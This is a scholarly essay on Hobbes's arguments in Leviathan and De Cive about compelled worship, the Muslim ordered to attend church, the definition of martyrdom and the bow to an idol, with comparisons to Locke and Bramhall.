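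Hobbes therefore says that the critic has authorized every private man to disobey. But a Muslim who stays at home and submits to execution does not oppose his sovereign by force. John Locke recommends this conduct in *A Letter Concerning Toleration* (1689), where he says that anyone whose ruler commands something his conscience condemns should abstain and "undergo the punishment". Locke adds that if the law concerns political matters and serves the public good, the subject's private judgment does not cancel his obligation to obey it.

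Many Anglicans called refusing an order and accepting the penalty "passive obedience," a phrase Hobbes ridiculed in *Behemoth*, his dialogue on the civil war. He argued that a law requires people to do something or to refrain from it, and a man who suffers the penalty has done neither. He also pointed out that guards bind prisoners on the way to execution because the prisoners would escape if they could. Hobbes is right that bearing a penalty is not obeying, but it doesn't follow that refusal threatens the state as rebellion does. He lets all subjects refuse an order to kill themselves, and he does not think this liberty dissolves the commonwealth.

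A better defence of Hobbes is that the exemption would be hard to limit. Other people can usually tell whether an order requires a man to wound himself or go without food, but they can't tell in the same way what his God forbids. A believer may object to attending church, and then to paying tithes or swearing oaths, as the Quakers did in the 1650s. If enough people refuse, officials cannot punish them all, and the law fails even though nobody has taken up arms.

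Even so, the penalty in Hobbes's example would discourage most people from using religion as a pretext. Hobbes comes close to admitting this when he writes that a man who is not glad of a just occasion of martyrdom only pretends to his faith, "to set some colour upon his own contumacy". By that standard, a man who accepts death without resisting shows that he is sincere. A few such refusals would do a sovereign very little harm. Hobbes had more reason to fear organised churches whose members refused together, and he needed to show that allowing individual refusals would lead to collective ones.

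### Is the true religion a special case?

Many of Hobbes's readers would have replied that the Christian and the Muslim are in different positions because Christianity is true. In their view, God commands the Christian to confess Christ and has given the Muslim no command to stay away from church. The golden rule allows such distinctions, just as a creditor can demand his money without allowing strangers to demand it too.

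Hobbes dismisses this reply with the words "true or false" and gives no argument against it. The reply is consistent as a claim about what God requires, and it resembles parts of Hobbes's own theory. He too puts a known command of God above the sovereign's, and he ties salvation to belief in Christ. By this standard, Hobbes would tell a Muslim to obey an order to attend church because he has no saving faith to lose, and a Christian to obey an order to attend a mosque because he would keep his faith.

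The reply fails as a rule that people could live by. A Muslim who hears that he should die only for the true religion will think of his own, so he will act just as he would if the rule were to die for whatever religion he believed. The same difficulty arises with rulers because, as Locke says, "the religion of every prince is orthodox to himself". If the magistrates of Geneva may use force against a religion they consider idolatrous, a neighbouring ruler may use it against the Reformed churches, and a ruler in India may use it against Christians. The critic can still say that those rulers would be wrong, but he has no argument they would accept, and he has given them one they can use against him.

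Hobbes and Locke both appeal to equal treatment, but Hobbes applies it to subjects and concludes that neither the Christian nor the Muslim may claim an exemption. Locke applies it to rulers. He imagines a law ordering all parents, including Jews, to have their children baptized. He argues that if forcing a Jew to take part in a rite against his own opinion is an injury, then forcing a Christian to do so is too.

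Locke's use of the principle fits the golden rule better, because the ruler is the one who does something to the Muslim. A Christian prince who would hate to be ordered to pray in a mosque has reason not to order a Muslim into a church. Hobbes does not raise the point, although he thinks the law of nature binds sovereigns as well as subjects. He could accept it and keep his conclusion, because a prince who gave the order would, like David with Uriah, sin against God without doing his subject an injustice. Similarly, Jolley reads Hobbes's praise of independent congregations as prudential advice to the sovereign, who would be foolish to impose worship that his subjects find offensive, and denies that it gives subjects any right to toleration.

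### Attending a service and denying a faith

The objector in chapter 42 asks about an order to say aloud that one does not believe in Christ, whereas Hobbes's Muslim only has to be present at a service. People attend other religions' services for weddings and funerals, or out of curiosity, without anyone supposing they have converted. A critic could therefore tell the Muslim to attend and the Christian to refuse to deny Christ without breaking the golden rule, since he would also let a Christian sit silently in a mosque and would not expect a Muslim to renounce Muhammad.

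This is probably the critic's best way out, but Hobbes could block it by supposing that the sovereign orders the Muslim to recite the Christian creed instead. A critic who says the Muslim should recite it must explain why a Christian should not recite a Muslim creed, and a critic who says the Muslim should refuse faces Hobbes's charge about disobedience again.

Attendance is not always so innocent, as Robert Persons had warned English Catholics, and Hobbes's own account of public worship supports Persons. In chapter 31 Hobbes says that a commonwealth is one person and should offer God one worship, and that subjects should use the gestures the sovereign ordains as signs of honour to God. If the Muslim's presence is one of those gestures, it is meant to signify honour to God as well as obedience to the king.

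### Locke's opposite conclusion

Locke agreed with Hobbes that nobody can believe on command. Beiner (2010), in *Three Versions of the Politics of Conscience*, finds almost the same doctrine in Hobbes, Locke and the Dutch philosopher Baruch Spinoza, all of whom thought it pointless for rulers to try to discipline belief. But Locke concluded in the *Letter* that rulers may not impose worship either. Stanton and Stuart-Buttle (2024), in *Hobbes, Locke, and the Christian Commonwealth*, note that Locke never explicitly engages with Hobbes in any of his writings. They attribute this silence to his determination to keep the business of government separate from that of religion.

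Locke moves from belief to worship in several steps.

1. Force cannot change what a person inwardly believes, and true religion consists in inward persuasion.
2. Someone who worships in a way that he thinks displeasing to God adds hypocrisy and contempt of God to his other sins.
3. To impose worship on people against their judgment is therefore "in effect to command them to offend God".
4. No one can abandon the care of his own salvation so far as to let another person choose his faith or worship, so the people cannot have given their ruler this power by consent.

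Hobbes accepts that force cannot produce belief, but he rejects Locke's second step. Without that step, Locke has shown only that subjects keep control of their beliefs, and they could still have agreed to worship as the sovereign directs. For Locke, the Muslim in church would be offending God, and the magistrate's order would not excuse him, whereas Hobbes had said that a compelled act belongs to the sovereign.

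Hobbes and Locke therefore disagree about whether outward worship matters to God when the worshipper does not mean it. In chapter 31 Hobbes says that reason directs people to honour God in public as well as in secret, and that no human power can turn naturally insulting acts into worship. He identifies these as acts that people would be ashamed to do in front of someone they revere, and sitting through a service is not like that. Most other gestures, in his view, mean what the commonwealth decides they mean, so the Muslim's presence can honour God whatever the Muslim thinks of the service. Locke holds that no worship is acceptable to God unless the worshipper believes that it is.

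Locke's charge of hypocrisy is weaker than his charge of contempt. A Muslim who attends under a known threat of death hardly deceives his neighbours, and he can't deceive God. But a man who does what he thinks God hates, because he fears the king more, may show contempt for God even if he deceives no one. Hobbes could answer that the Muslim obeys God by keeping his covenant with the sovereign, since the law of nature is God's law. That would satisfy a Muslim who accepted Hobbes's account of the covenant, but not one who thought God had forbidden the service, and Locke is concerned with what the worshipper himself believes.

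Locke's other argument, that penalties cannot save souls, does not work against Hobbes. Locke asks why a magistrate who isn't trying to save people should care enough about articles of faith to make laws about them, and he mocks a religion that makes men "dissemble and tell lies, both to God and man". Hobbes's sovereign makes such laws to give the commonwealth a single public worship, not to save anyone. Beiner emphasises that Hobbes asks only for outward conformity and leaves secret worship free. The Muslim could say his own prayers at home after the service, provided he kept out of public view.

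Even if Hobbes had accepted Locke's view of worship, he would still have asked who decides whether a law exceeds the ruler's authority. Locke answers that no judge on earth stands between the supreme magistrate and the people, and that God alone will decide. Until then, he says, each person should care first for his own soul and then for the public peace. Locke admits that when people can no longer contest a matter by law, they begin to contest it by force. Hobbes designed the sovereign to prevent this, so he could reject Locke's exemption on grounds of peace even if the Muslim's attendance did offend God.

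Locke excluded atheists from toleration because he thought that oaths could not bind them. Beiner cites Jeremy Waldron's objection that Locke's argument about belief protects atheists as much as anyone, since force cannot convert them either. Locke also would not tolerate a Muslim who owed blind obedience to the Mufti of Constantinople, because the Mufti obeyed the Ottoman emperor. He objected to the Muslim's allegiance to a foreign ruler, not to the falsity of his religion. Hobbes's imaginary subject keeps his religion in his heart and has given no sign of serving another prince, so under Locke's principles he would have no obligation to go to church.

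## The Christian martyrs

Hobbes's treatment of Naaman seems to insult the martyrs, whom Christians had honoured for sixteen centuries. If a believer may deny Christ aloud on command and keep his faith in his heart, the early Christians who died rather than deny him could have lived. Hobbes raises this objection himself in chapter 42 of *Leviathan*, directly after the case of the Muslim, when he asks whether the martyrs in the history of the Church "have needlessly cast away their lives".

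Hobbes distinguishes two groups when he asks whether the Christian martyrs died needlessly. Some, he says, had a calling to preach the kingdom of Christ openly, while God required nothing of the others beyond their own faith. He defends the deaths of the preachers, with conditions. He never says that the others died needlessly, but his argument implies it, because they could have obeyed their sovereign and kept their faith.

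### Who counts as a witness

*Martyr* is the Greek word for a witness, and Hobbes defines a martyr as "a witness of the resurrection of Jesus the Messiah". A witness must have seen what he testifies to, "or else his testimony is not good". Hobbes infers that only someone who knew Jesus in life and saw him again after his death can properly be a martyr, which limits the term to the original disciples.

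Hobbes's evidence is Peter's speech in the first chapter of Acts, when the apostles needed a replacement for Judas. Peter says that the new man must have kept company with them from the baptism of John until the ascension, so that he can join them as a witness of the resurrection. This shows what a man needed to become one of the twelve, but not that nobody else could be a witness. The Authorised Version calls Stephen (Acts 22:20) and Antipas (Revelation 2:13) martyrs, and the Bible does not say that either had known Jesus. Hobbes does not discuss those verses here.

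Hobbes includes later Christians by adding a second degree of martyr. People who never saw Jesus can testify only that their predecessors said these things, and Hobbes calls them "second martyrs, or martyrs of Christ's witnesses". A court would call their evidence hearsay, and by Hobbes's own rule it is not good testimony. He may have kept them because otherwise there would be no martyrs after the first century or so, and his answer would exclude most of the people the objection was about.

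Martyrs of either degree must testify to the one necessary article, that Jesus is the Christ. Hobbes says that a man who opposes the civil law for every doctrine he draws from the Acts or Epistles is very far from being a martyr, and that God doesn't require anyone to die for tenets that serve "the ambition or profit of the clergy". Hobbes treats the resurrection and the article as the same truth, since a dead man cannot reign as king. But a disciple could see that Jesus was alive, though not that he was the king whom the prophets had promised. If a witness must have seen what he attests, even Peter was a witness only to the resurrection.

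A martyr also needs a warrant to preach to unbelievers. Hobbes says that Christ sent his apostles and seventy disciples, not everyone who believed. He sent them "as sheep amongst wolves" and not as sheep to other sheep, because someone who already believes needs no witness. A man who preaches on his own authority therefore has no obligation to die for it. Hobbes carelessly says that such a man may be "a witness, and consequently a martyr", but in the next sentence he says that nobody without a warrant can be a martyr of either degree. The rest of the passage fits the stricter statement.

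Finally, Hobbes holds that testimony makes someone a martyr, whether or not he dies for it. By this definition the apostle John, who according to tradition died of old age, was as much a martyr as Peter. Hobbes is right that the Greek word means "witness", but Christians had long used it for people who died, and the objector was asking about the dead. The definition alone cannot show whether they died needlessly. To answer that, Hobbes has to rely on their calling, which required those whom Christ sent to testify whatever the consequences.

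Because Hobbes thinks of faith as trust in a speaker, a martyr's death ought to matter more to him than his definition allows. A witness who dies rather than retract gives his hearers strong evidence that he is sincere. Hardly anyone would have believed apostles who denied the resurrection whenever a magistrate told them to. This would be a good reason for withholding Naaman's licence from preachers, though Hobbes does not give it here. It also helps to explain why he cares so much about seeing, since a sincere man who relies on hearsay may still be mistaken.

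### Six cases

Hobbes does not apply his conditions to any particular martyr in this passage. The table applies them to six people or types. "Stated" marks results that Hobbes gives himself, and "inferred" marks results that follow from his conditions and from what he says elsewhere in *Leviathan*.

| Case | Witness of the risen Christ? | Testified to the one article? | Sent to unbelievers? | Result |
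|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peter | Yes | Yes | Yes, by Christ | First degree (stated: the twelve apostles were martyrs by office) |
| Paul | Yes, but had not known Jesus in life | Yes | Yes, through the church at Antioch | First degree by a looser rule (stated); not by the strict rule (inferred) |
| Stephen | Only in a vision just before his death | Probably | Doubtful, since he was a deacon | Unclear (inferred) |
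| Polycarp | No | Yes | Yes, as a bishop | Second degree (inferred) |
| A Protestant burned under Mary I | No | Usually not | No | Not a martyr (inferred) |
| A self-appointed missionary | No | Yes | No | Not a martyr, and not obliged to die (stated) |

Paul persecuted Christians before his conversion and had not been a disciple, so he fails the rule that a martyr must have known Jesus before and after the resurrection. Later in chapter 42 Hobbes relaxes the rule, requiring only that an apostle have seen Christ after the resurrection, or have known him before it and seen his works. Paul "was a competent witness" because Christ appeared to him on the road to Damascus, and his companion Barnabas qualifies because he had been a disciple before the crucifixion. The looser rule admits Paul but defeats the rule's purpose, because Barnabas, if he knew Jesus only before his death, had not seen the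 resurrection he attested.

Paul's vision raises another problem for Hobbes. In chapter 27 he says that a man who breaks the law because of a dream or "pretended vision", his own or anyone else's, abandons the law of nature. Hobbes could reply that Paul's vision was genuine, or that Paul's mission did not rest on it alone, since the church at Antioch had authorized him. But the Christians of Antioch were private subjects of the Roman emperor, and Hobbes says that no subject of a heathen state could lawfully teach the people without the sovereign's permission. He doesn't explain how a congregation could authorize what the emperor had not allowed. His best answer is that the Holy Ghost had called Paul and the congregation only declared it, but that answer lets a private religious assembly judge who has a call from God.

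The church has traditionally honoured Stephen as its first martyr. In the book of Acts the congregation elects him as one of seven deacons, and a crowd stones him after he addresses the Jewish council. Hobbes says that deacons looked after the congregation's money and tables, although they sometimes preached as well, "as St. Stephen did". He also says that gifts alone did not make anyone an officer of the church without a calling and election to teach. On that account Stephen had no warrant and would not be a martyr, although Acts uses the word for him. He has a stronger claim to be a witness, because shortly before the stoning he says that he sees the Son of man standing at the right hand of God. If Paul's vision made him a competent witness, Stephen's should too.

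Polycarp, the bishop of Smyrna, fits the second degree better than anyone. The Romans burned him there in about the middle of the second century. According to his church's letter about his death, the governor told him to swear by the emperor's fortune and revile Christ. Polycarp refused, and offered to explain Christianity if the governor would name a day. Irenaeus, a later bishop who had heard Polycarp as a boy, reported that he had known the apostle John, so Polycarp was repeating an eyewitness's testimony to an unbeliever. The letter also describes how a man named Quintus gave himself up to the authorities, lost his nerve and sacrificed to the gods. The church wrote that it did not praise people who volunteer, so it would have agreed with Hobbes about self-appointed martyrs.

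The Protestants who died under Mary I, the Catholic queen of England from 1553 to 1558, would have been the hardest case for Hobbes's readers to accept. Her government burned nearly 300 people, and John Foxe's *Acts and Monuments*, popularly called the *Book of Martyrs*, made them heroes of the English Reformation. Many of them died for denying that Christ's body was present in the bread at mass. Mary and her judges already believed that Jesus was the Christ, so on Hobbes's view the accused were not dying for that article and had no unbelievers to convert.

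Their ministers also lack the warrant Hobbes requires. In chapter 42 he says that congregations elected their own pastors until rulers became Christians, and that the sovereign, as representative of the church, then had the right to choose them. Under Mary, a secret Protestant congregation in London chose its own ministers, and her government burned one of them, John Rough, in 1557. The Christians of Antioch had also acted without their ruler's permission when they sent out Paul, but for Hobbes the difference is that Mary was a Christian. So a minister loses his claim to martyrdom because his persecutor shares his basic creed, which Foxe's readers would have found perverse.

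The rule is at least impartial. It would also exclude Edmund Campion, a Jesuit whom Elizabeth's government executed in 1581, because Rome had sent him to a country that already professed Christ. By the time Hobbes wrote, the clearest remaining candidate for martyrdom was a missionary whom a Christian sovereign had sent to a non-Christian country.

### Martyrdom in *De Cive*

Nine years before *Leviathan*, Hobbes told ordinary Christians to accept martyrdom rather than resist a prince they could not obey. In *De Cive*, chapter 18, article 13, he says that Christians owe non-Christian princes obedience in all temporal matters, but should follow "some christian Church" in matters of God's worship. They must not resist princes whom they cannot obey, because resistance would break the civil covenant, so he tells them to "Goe to Christ by Martyrdome".

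The spelling comes from a 1651 English translation, which Hobbes probably did not make himself. English readers could therefore buy *De Cive* and *Leviathan* in the same year and find different advice in them.

Hobbes says that anyone who thinks this "an hard saying" does not believe with his whole heart that Jesus is the Christ, because a true believer would want to die and be with Christ. He accuses such a man of using a "feigned Christian Faith" to escape the obedience he has promised to the state.

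The advice follows from earlier parts of the chapter. In article 11 Hobbes counts apostasy, which is renouncing the article of faith that Jesus is the Christ after once accepting it, as treason against God, along with atheism and idolatry. If denying Christ aloud is apostasy, then by the test of eternal death a subject ordered to do so must refuse and accept the penalty.

Martinich observes, and Jolley agrees, that *De Cive* does not oblige Christians to obey such a sovereign when he forbids their faith. This is imprecise, because Hobbes not only releases Christians from that obligation but also tells them to die. He still requires them to obey the same sovereign in all temporal matters.

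By 1651 Hobbes had changed his position in three respects. A Christian whom an infidel sovereign orders to deny Christ may now obey. Martyrdom, which in *De Cive* meant dying for Christ and was open to every believer, now belongs only to witnesses with a warrant. And a subject is no longer to follow a Christian church in worship against his ruler's law. In chapter 42 of *Leviathan* Hobbes says that a subject may believe private teachers whose advice conflicts with the law, but may not follow it in his actions, "nor in his discourse with other men". Hobbes still forbade resistance, and he still suspected the sincerity of anyone who would neither obey nor die willingly.

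### Why Hobbes changed his mind

Hobbes does not mention the change in the relevant chapters of *Leviathan*, so any explanation has to be indirect. Jolley's view that Hobbes counts only inward belief as true worship explains the position of 1651 better than it explains the change, because Hobbes had already separated faith from profession in *De Cive*, only nine articles before he recommended martyrdom. In 1642 he did not yet hold that a Christian could safely profess unbelief on command.

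His new account of the afterlife may have helped him reach this position. In *Leviathan* he denies that the soul is naturally immortal, and argues that the kingdom of God will be on earth after the resurrection and that the wicked will suffer a second death instead of endless torment. He had said very little about these questions in *De Cive*. *Hobbes's Eschatology and Scriptural Interpretation in Leviathan* (2022) examines his biblical case for the new doctrine. The doctrine makes the old advice misleading, because a martyr does not go to Christ until Christ returns. But martyrs could still hope for eternal life and sinners still had to fear eternal death, so the doctrine does not by itself make denial safe.

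A related change in *Leviathan* matters more. Hobbes says in chapter 42 that the period between Christ's ascension and the general resurrection is "not a reigning, but a regeneration", in which Christ's ministers prepare people for his return. If Christ is not yet reigning, it is harder to call a subject who denies him aloud a traitor to his king, as Hobbes had in *De Cive*. This explanation is incomplete, because in chapter 17 of *De Cive* Hobbes had already placed the beginning of Christ's kingdom at his second coming. He may have noticed by 1651 that this was inconsistent with calling apostasy treason in the present.

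The civil war probably influenced Hobbes's new definition of a martyr too. He published *De Cive* before the fighting began in England, and by 1651 he had seen what men would do in the name of religion. Parliament's supporters had honoured victims on their own side as martyrs, and Charles I called himself "the martyr of the people" on the scaffold in 1649. Under Hobbes's definition neither side could claim the title, though there is no direct evidence that he had these claims in mind.

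Some scholars think Hobbes's target was heroism itself. In a passage reproduced in *Hobbes on Heroes*, a short notice in the American religious magazine First Things, Laurie Bagby argues that Hobbes wanted to undermine any idea of heroism because he thought fear of death should decide people's political and religious choices. In her view, the Christian hero was the greatest obstacle to this plan, since religious zeal makes people most indifferent to survival. McClure (2016) similarly argues that Hobbes set out to make people more afraid of death than they naturally are by weakening belief in an afterlife and the desire for lasting fame.

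*De Cive* supports Bagby on one point. In article 14, immediately after recommending martyrdom, Hobbes compares the canonization of saints with the heathen practice of turning men into gods. He says that a pope who can offer so great a reward to another ruler's subjects may bring those greedy for glory "to dare, and doe any thing". He adds that the Decii, Romans who gave up their lives in battle, also sought an honourable name with posterity. A narrower definition of martyrdom would make that reward harder to offer. But Hobbes already held this view of glory when he recommended martyrdom, so it cannot by itself explain the change.

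Bagby also overstates the case when she says Hobbes wished to undermine any idea of heroism. In *Leviathan* he calls martyr "so honourable a name" and gives it to the apostles, and he allows that some "generous natures" keep the law without fear. He was trying to control who could claim the name. First Things objects that he failed to see that martyrs seek a glory beyond death because they hope for resurrection. Hobbes did see this, since by his own test it is madness to save one's life at the cost of eternal life, but he denied that most of the people who died had faced that choice.

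The title of Motuzaite's *Hobbes' Wegrationalisierung des Märtyrertums* (2022) refers, roughly, to Hobbes "rationalising away" martyrdom. The phrase describes the effect of Hobbes's conditions for martyrdom well, since each has a reason behind it and together they exclude nearly everyone after the first few centuries. It fits the apostles less well, because Hobbes traced all later Christian belief to their testimony and so needed it to be good. He could not have treated their deaths as a mistake without damaging the one article of faith he thought necessary.

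### Advice to those who choose to suffer

An ordinary Christian who does not meet these conditions can still refuse to obey. At the end of chapter 43, Hobbes advises such people to expect their reward in heaven and neither complain nor rebel. This seems to conflict with chapter 42, where he says that a man who preaches without a warrant should not complain if he loses the reward he expects. Hobbes may be talking about different people, since the man in chapter 42 has taken on the work of an apostle without a commission, whereas a Christian in chapter 43 may only have refused to say or do something against his faith. Or Hobbes may be promising nothing in chapter 43 and mean only that sufferers should look to heaven for any reward instead of seeking power or revenge on earth. On either reading, the layman's refusal is not a martyrdom by the definition in chapter 42. Yet right after giving this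 advice, Hobbes speaks of being glad of a "just occasion of martyrdom", as if the name still applied to Christians in general, as it had in *De Cive*.

Hobbes forbids complaint because he thinks a sincere believer would welcome the occasion for martyrdom. This supports the ban on rebellion better than the ban on complaint. A man can be glad of his reward and still think that his ruler did wrong to kill him, and Hobbes himself thinks that David sinned when he had Uriah killed. The martyrs of the New Testament also protested. Stephen told the members of the council that they were murderers. When the magistrates of Philippi had Paul beaten without a trial, he refused to leave prison until they came in person to release him, and he later appealed to the emperor against his accusers. Hobbes could accept the appeal, since Roman law gave Paul that right, but Stephen's speech is plainly a complaint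 against lawful authorities.

In chapter 43 Hobbes asks what infidel king would persecute so obedient a subject as a Christian, but Roman rulers had done so. In about the year 112 Pliny the Younger, a Roman governor in what is now northern Turkey, wrote to the emperor Trajan about Christians who had been denounced to him. Some former members told him that they used to meet before dawn to sing to Christ and swear not to commit theft or adultery, and Pliny found nothing in their practices worse than superstition. He still executed those who three times refused to deny that they were Christians, because he thought their obstinacy deserved punishment whatever their belief was. He released those who invoked the gods, offered incense to the emperor's image and cursed Christ. Trajan approved of how he had handled the cases.

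Hobbes could say that these Christians were not the obedient subjects he described, because they refused a lawful order they could have obeyed without giving up their inward faith. Pliny tested only outward acts, which Naaman's licence would have allowed every layman among them to perform. But Pliny had heard that real Christians could not be made to do any of these things, and the people he executed evidently thought that cursing Christ was more than a sign of obedience to Rome.

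## The layman and the pastor ordered to worship an idol

In chapter 45 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes considers orders like Pliny's and asks whether someone who bows to an idol to save his life commits idolatry. He answers no, but he thinks some people who do it sin in another way.

Hobbes argues in the same chapter that Christian worship can also be idolatry. Adoring the consecrated bread of the mass is idolatry, he says, unless Christ meant literally that it was his body. He wrote most of *Leviathan* in Paris, where a Protestant might have to decide whether to kneel when a priest carried the bread past him in the street.

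### Honour, worship and idolatry

For Hobbes, to honour someone is to think highly of his power, which is an opinion nobody else can see. Worship consists of the words and actions that show honour, such as praying, obeying and serving diligently. Hobbes calls these worship "whether those words and actions be sincere or feigned".

Whether worship is civil or divine depends on what the worshipper believes about its object. A man who lies flat before a king he believes is only a man gives him civil worship. A man who takes off his hat in church because he thinks it is God's house gives divine worship. Catholic theologians had separated *latria*, the worship due to God alone, from *dulia*, the honour they gave to the saints. Hobbes replies that the Greek words only described kinds of service, one of them slavery, and that Scripture uses both for the service of God.

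Hobbes defines worshipping an image as voluntarily doing things that are signs of honouring its material, the imaginary being it represents, or both. A man who bares his head before a prince's empty throne honours the prince, but he commits idolatry if he presents a petition to the throne. So does a man who freely prays to a king for fair weather, which only God can give.

Hobbes also counts as idolaters some people who mean to honour the true God. They include anyone who thinks God lives in an image, and anyone who uses an image as a reminder of God when a private person has set it up. Hobbes stresses that the second commandment forbids people to make images "to thyself". Moses made the bronze serpent on God's orders, but Aaron made the golden calf without such authority. God was then king of the Jews, and Hobbes compares their worship of images they had invented to deposing a king.

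First Things' *Defining Idolatry Down* summarises a 2006 article by the historian Jonathan Sheehan, who argues that Hobbes left hardly any difference between idolatry and true worship. According to Sheehan, Hobbes thought that people's ideas of God come from the imagination and that the sovereign decides which signs count as honour. Sheehan's conclusion goes too far, because Hobbes still distinguishes worship that God has authorised from worship that people have invented.

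Sheehan quotes Hobbes's advice that if a ruler commands people to worship God in an image, among those who think this honourable, "truly it is to be done". The line comes from chapter 15 of *De Cive*, where Hobbes limits it in a note to people who have only natural reason to guide them. People whom God has forbidden to practise idolatry by a covenant, old or new, must not, he says, worship in this way even if the commonwealth orders it.

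### Why a frightened bow is not idolatry

In *Leviathan* Hobbes imagines a king who forces a man, on pain of death, to pray to him for something only God can do.

1. The prayer shows that the man wants to live, and does not show that he inwardly honours the king as a god.
2. Whatever is not a sign of inward honour is not worship, and so is not idolatry.
3. The man also gives no scandal, which means leading others into sin by seeming to approve it. However "wise or learned" he is, onlookers can infer only that he was afraid.

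Hobbes adds that the act is the sovereign's, as he had said of Naaman.

The argument seems to conflict with Hobbes's statement that feigned worship is still worship, but the two are consistent if a sign of honour is anything that would lead an onlooker to infer honour. A courtier who flatters a vain king gives such a sign even if he secretly despises him, but a man who prays under a threat that everyone knows about does not. On this reading, the man is not worshipping because other people can see he is under threat, whatever he privately thinks of the idol.

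Hobbes's word "voluntarily" does not help him, since he thinks people who act from fear still act voluntarily. He needs the argument about signs, which depends on onlookers keeping the penalty in mind. If everyone has obeyed a law for sixty years, nobody sees an execution, and children grow up watching their neighbours kneel. They learn little from this about what any one neighbour thinks, but they may well learn to worship the idol.

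The commandment is also a problem for Hobbes, because it goes on to forbid bowing down to images. He twice quotes the words about making an image, and both times stops before that clause. When Bramhall accused him of licensing an idolatrous act, Hobbes answered that the bishop had misunderstood "worship", which means showing inward honour by outward signs. This explains why Hobbes would not call a bow made out of fear worship, but it does not show that God permits the bow.

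### What makes the pastor different

Hobbes then describes what he calls scandalous worship, which is only "seeming worship" by someone who may detest the idol. It is a sin in people whose conduct others take as a guide, because their followers will conclude that idolatry is lawful. Hobbes says that anyone who copies an obscure neighbour instead has no reason to do so and is only looking for an excuse.

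Hobbes says that an unlearned subject who detests an idol but bows to it on pain of death "doth well", though he would do better if he had the courage to die. A pastor who does the same commits a sinful scandal and also deserts his charge. Hobbes also considers a layman whom others admire for his knowledge.

| Who bows from fear | Idolatry? | Scandal? | Broken undertaking? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlearned subject | No | No | No |
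| Admired layman | No | Yes, unless his fear is evident | No |
| Pastor | No | Yes, unless his fear is evident | Yes |

Hobbes says that a pastor or an admired layman gives scandal unless he makes his fear and unwillingness "as evident as the worship". This exception reconciles the passage with his earlier claim that even a learned man gives no scandal when he obeys out of terror of the king, since everyone knows about that terror. But a law that punishes refusal with death would normally be just as public, so in the case Hobbes describes, onlookers could see why the pastor bowed, and he would give no scandal either. Hobbes leaves out the exception when he sums up the chapter, perhaps because it excuses so many people.

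If the congregation can see that their pastor is terrified, they may still learn from him that a Christian is allowed to bow to save his life. But Hobbes believes this about ordinary Christians, so the pastor's bow is wrong in this case only because he has undertaken not to give way.

In chapter 42 Hobbes distinguishes servants, who must do what their condition requires, from ministers, who are bound only by what they have undertaken. A preacher among unbelievers has accepted a dangerous job. Ordinary Christians have undertaken much less. Hobbes says that in baptism they promise to follow the apostles' teaching but do not set up another authority over their outward actions. In his reply to Bramhall, he says that someone who undertakes to preach against the pope sins if he abandons his commission for fear of the fire, but "a mere Traveller" does not.

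Hobbes treats soldiers in much the same way. In chapter 21 he says that a timid man who runs from battle out of fear acts dishonourably but not unjustly. A man who has enlisted loses that excuse and may not run without his captain's leave. The comparison helps answer an objection from Hobbes's own theory, that nobody can promise not to defend his life. The soldier promises to stay where he may be killed, which is different from promising to let someone kill him, and the pastor has arguably promised something similar.

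### Why the sovereign's command does not excuse him

If the sovereign owns a compelled act, he should own the pastor's bow too, and the pastor would then have done nothing wrong.

Hobbes could answer that the pastor's fault is an omission. The sovereign may own the bow, but he cannot own the failure to preach Christ, because he never promised to preach. This reply fits the phrase about an unexecuted commission, but it does not cover a pastor who bows once and preaches the next day. It is also unclear why compulsion should make the sovereign responsible for the pastor's bow but not for the pastor's silence.

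The rule from chapter 27 that a command does not excuse injury to a third person fits the case of scandal better. If the pastor's example leads someone else into idolatry, the pastor and the king are both to blame. But the pastor can share the blame only if the bow was partly his own act, which Hobbes denied in Naaman's case.

The distinction is easier to defend without the claim about ownership. Fear of death excuses a person who never agreed to face the danger, but the pastor did agree to face it. That explains why Hobbes treats the layman and the pastor differently even though the same king gives them the same order.

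### Better, but not required

Hobbes can consistently hold that private believers have no calling to die and that the unlearned subject would do better to die. People often admire what nobody is obliged to do, so he can praise one man's courage without blaming another for lacking it.

The remark even follows from his account of worship. A man who dies because he will not bow to an idol gives very strong evidence that he honours God, so by Hobbes's definition his refusal is itself an act of worship. Hobbes also admires people who refuse to live by deceit, whereas the subject who bows saves his life by pretending. In chapter 15 he says that a rare "gallantness of courage" makes a person's conduct just, because it makes him scorn to owe the comfort of his life to fraud or a broken promise.

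Bramhall feared that Hobbes's praise of dying was "said in jest", and asked how people could be martyrs if only those who had known Christ on earth qualified. He overlooked Hobbes's second degree of martyr, though an unlearned man who refuses to bow does not qualify for that either. Such a refusal is better than bowing, but Hobbes has no name for it.

The test of eternal death causes more trouble, as it did for Naaman's licence, because it makes refusal unjust wherever obeying does not endanger the soul. Hobbes could avoid this by saying that an order to worship an idol does not bind a Christian. The subject would then be free to refuse, and fear would excuse him if he obeyed. This is close to the rule in the note to *De Cive*, plus the excuse for fear. Hobbes's praise of the man who dies rather than worship seems to assume that the subject is free to refuse.

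### The layman whom others admire

The second book of Maccabees contains a good example of the layman Hobbes admires, though Hobbes does not use it here. Eleazar, a scribe of ninety, lives under a king who is forcing Jews to eat pork. The officials, who are old friends of his, suggest that he bring his own lawful meat and pretend to eat the pork. He refuses because young people might think he had changed his religion in old age, and he is beaten to death. His reason is almost exactly Hobbes's, and the plan would have failed Hobbes's test because it was meant to hide his unwillingness.

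Eleazar has not undertaken to guide anyone, but his reputation gives him a duty that an obscure man does not have. This is awkward for Hobbes, who usually derives obligations from a person's own acts. Hobbes might reply that the law of nature forbids us to harm others, and that a man with influence can do more harm.

The admired man can fulfil this duty without dying by making his fear plain, but that is not always safe. If he says as he kneels that he is doing it only to stay alive, a king who wants his subjects to honour the idol could treat the remark as a new offence. If he keeps quiet, he has to hope his neighbours realise that he is kneeling out of fear.

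When Hobbes answered Bramhall, he mentioned only the pastor and "the Sheep of his Flock" and left out the admired layman. This made his position look simpler and more permissive than it is in *Leviathan*.

### A pastor whom the sovereign appointed

The pastor's case depends on a promise, so it matters who he made it to. Hobbes says in chapter 42 that pastors are ministers of Christ. He also says that in a Christian commonwealth every pastor except the sovereign holds his office by civil right, much as judges and army commanders do. He thinks a bishop should describe himself as bishop by the favour of the king.

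A king who appointed a pastor might turn to idols and order him to bow to one. If the pastor's charge came only from the king, the king could change it and the pastor would betray nobody by obeying, but the king couldn't release him from a charge that came from Christ. Hobbes needs the charge to come from Christ, because he says in chapter 45 that the pastor sins as "Christ's messenger".

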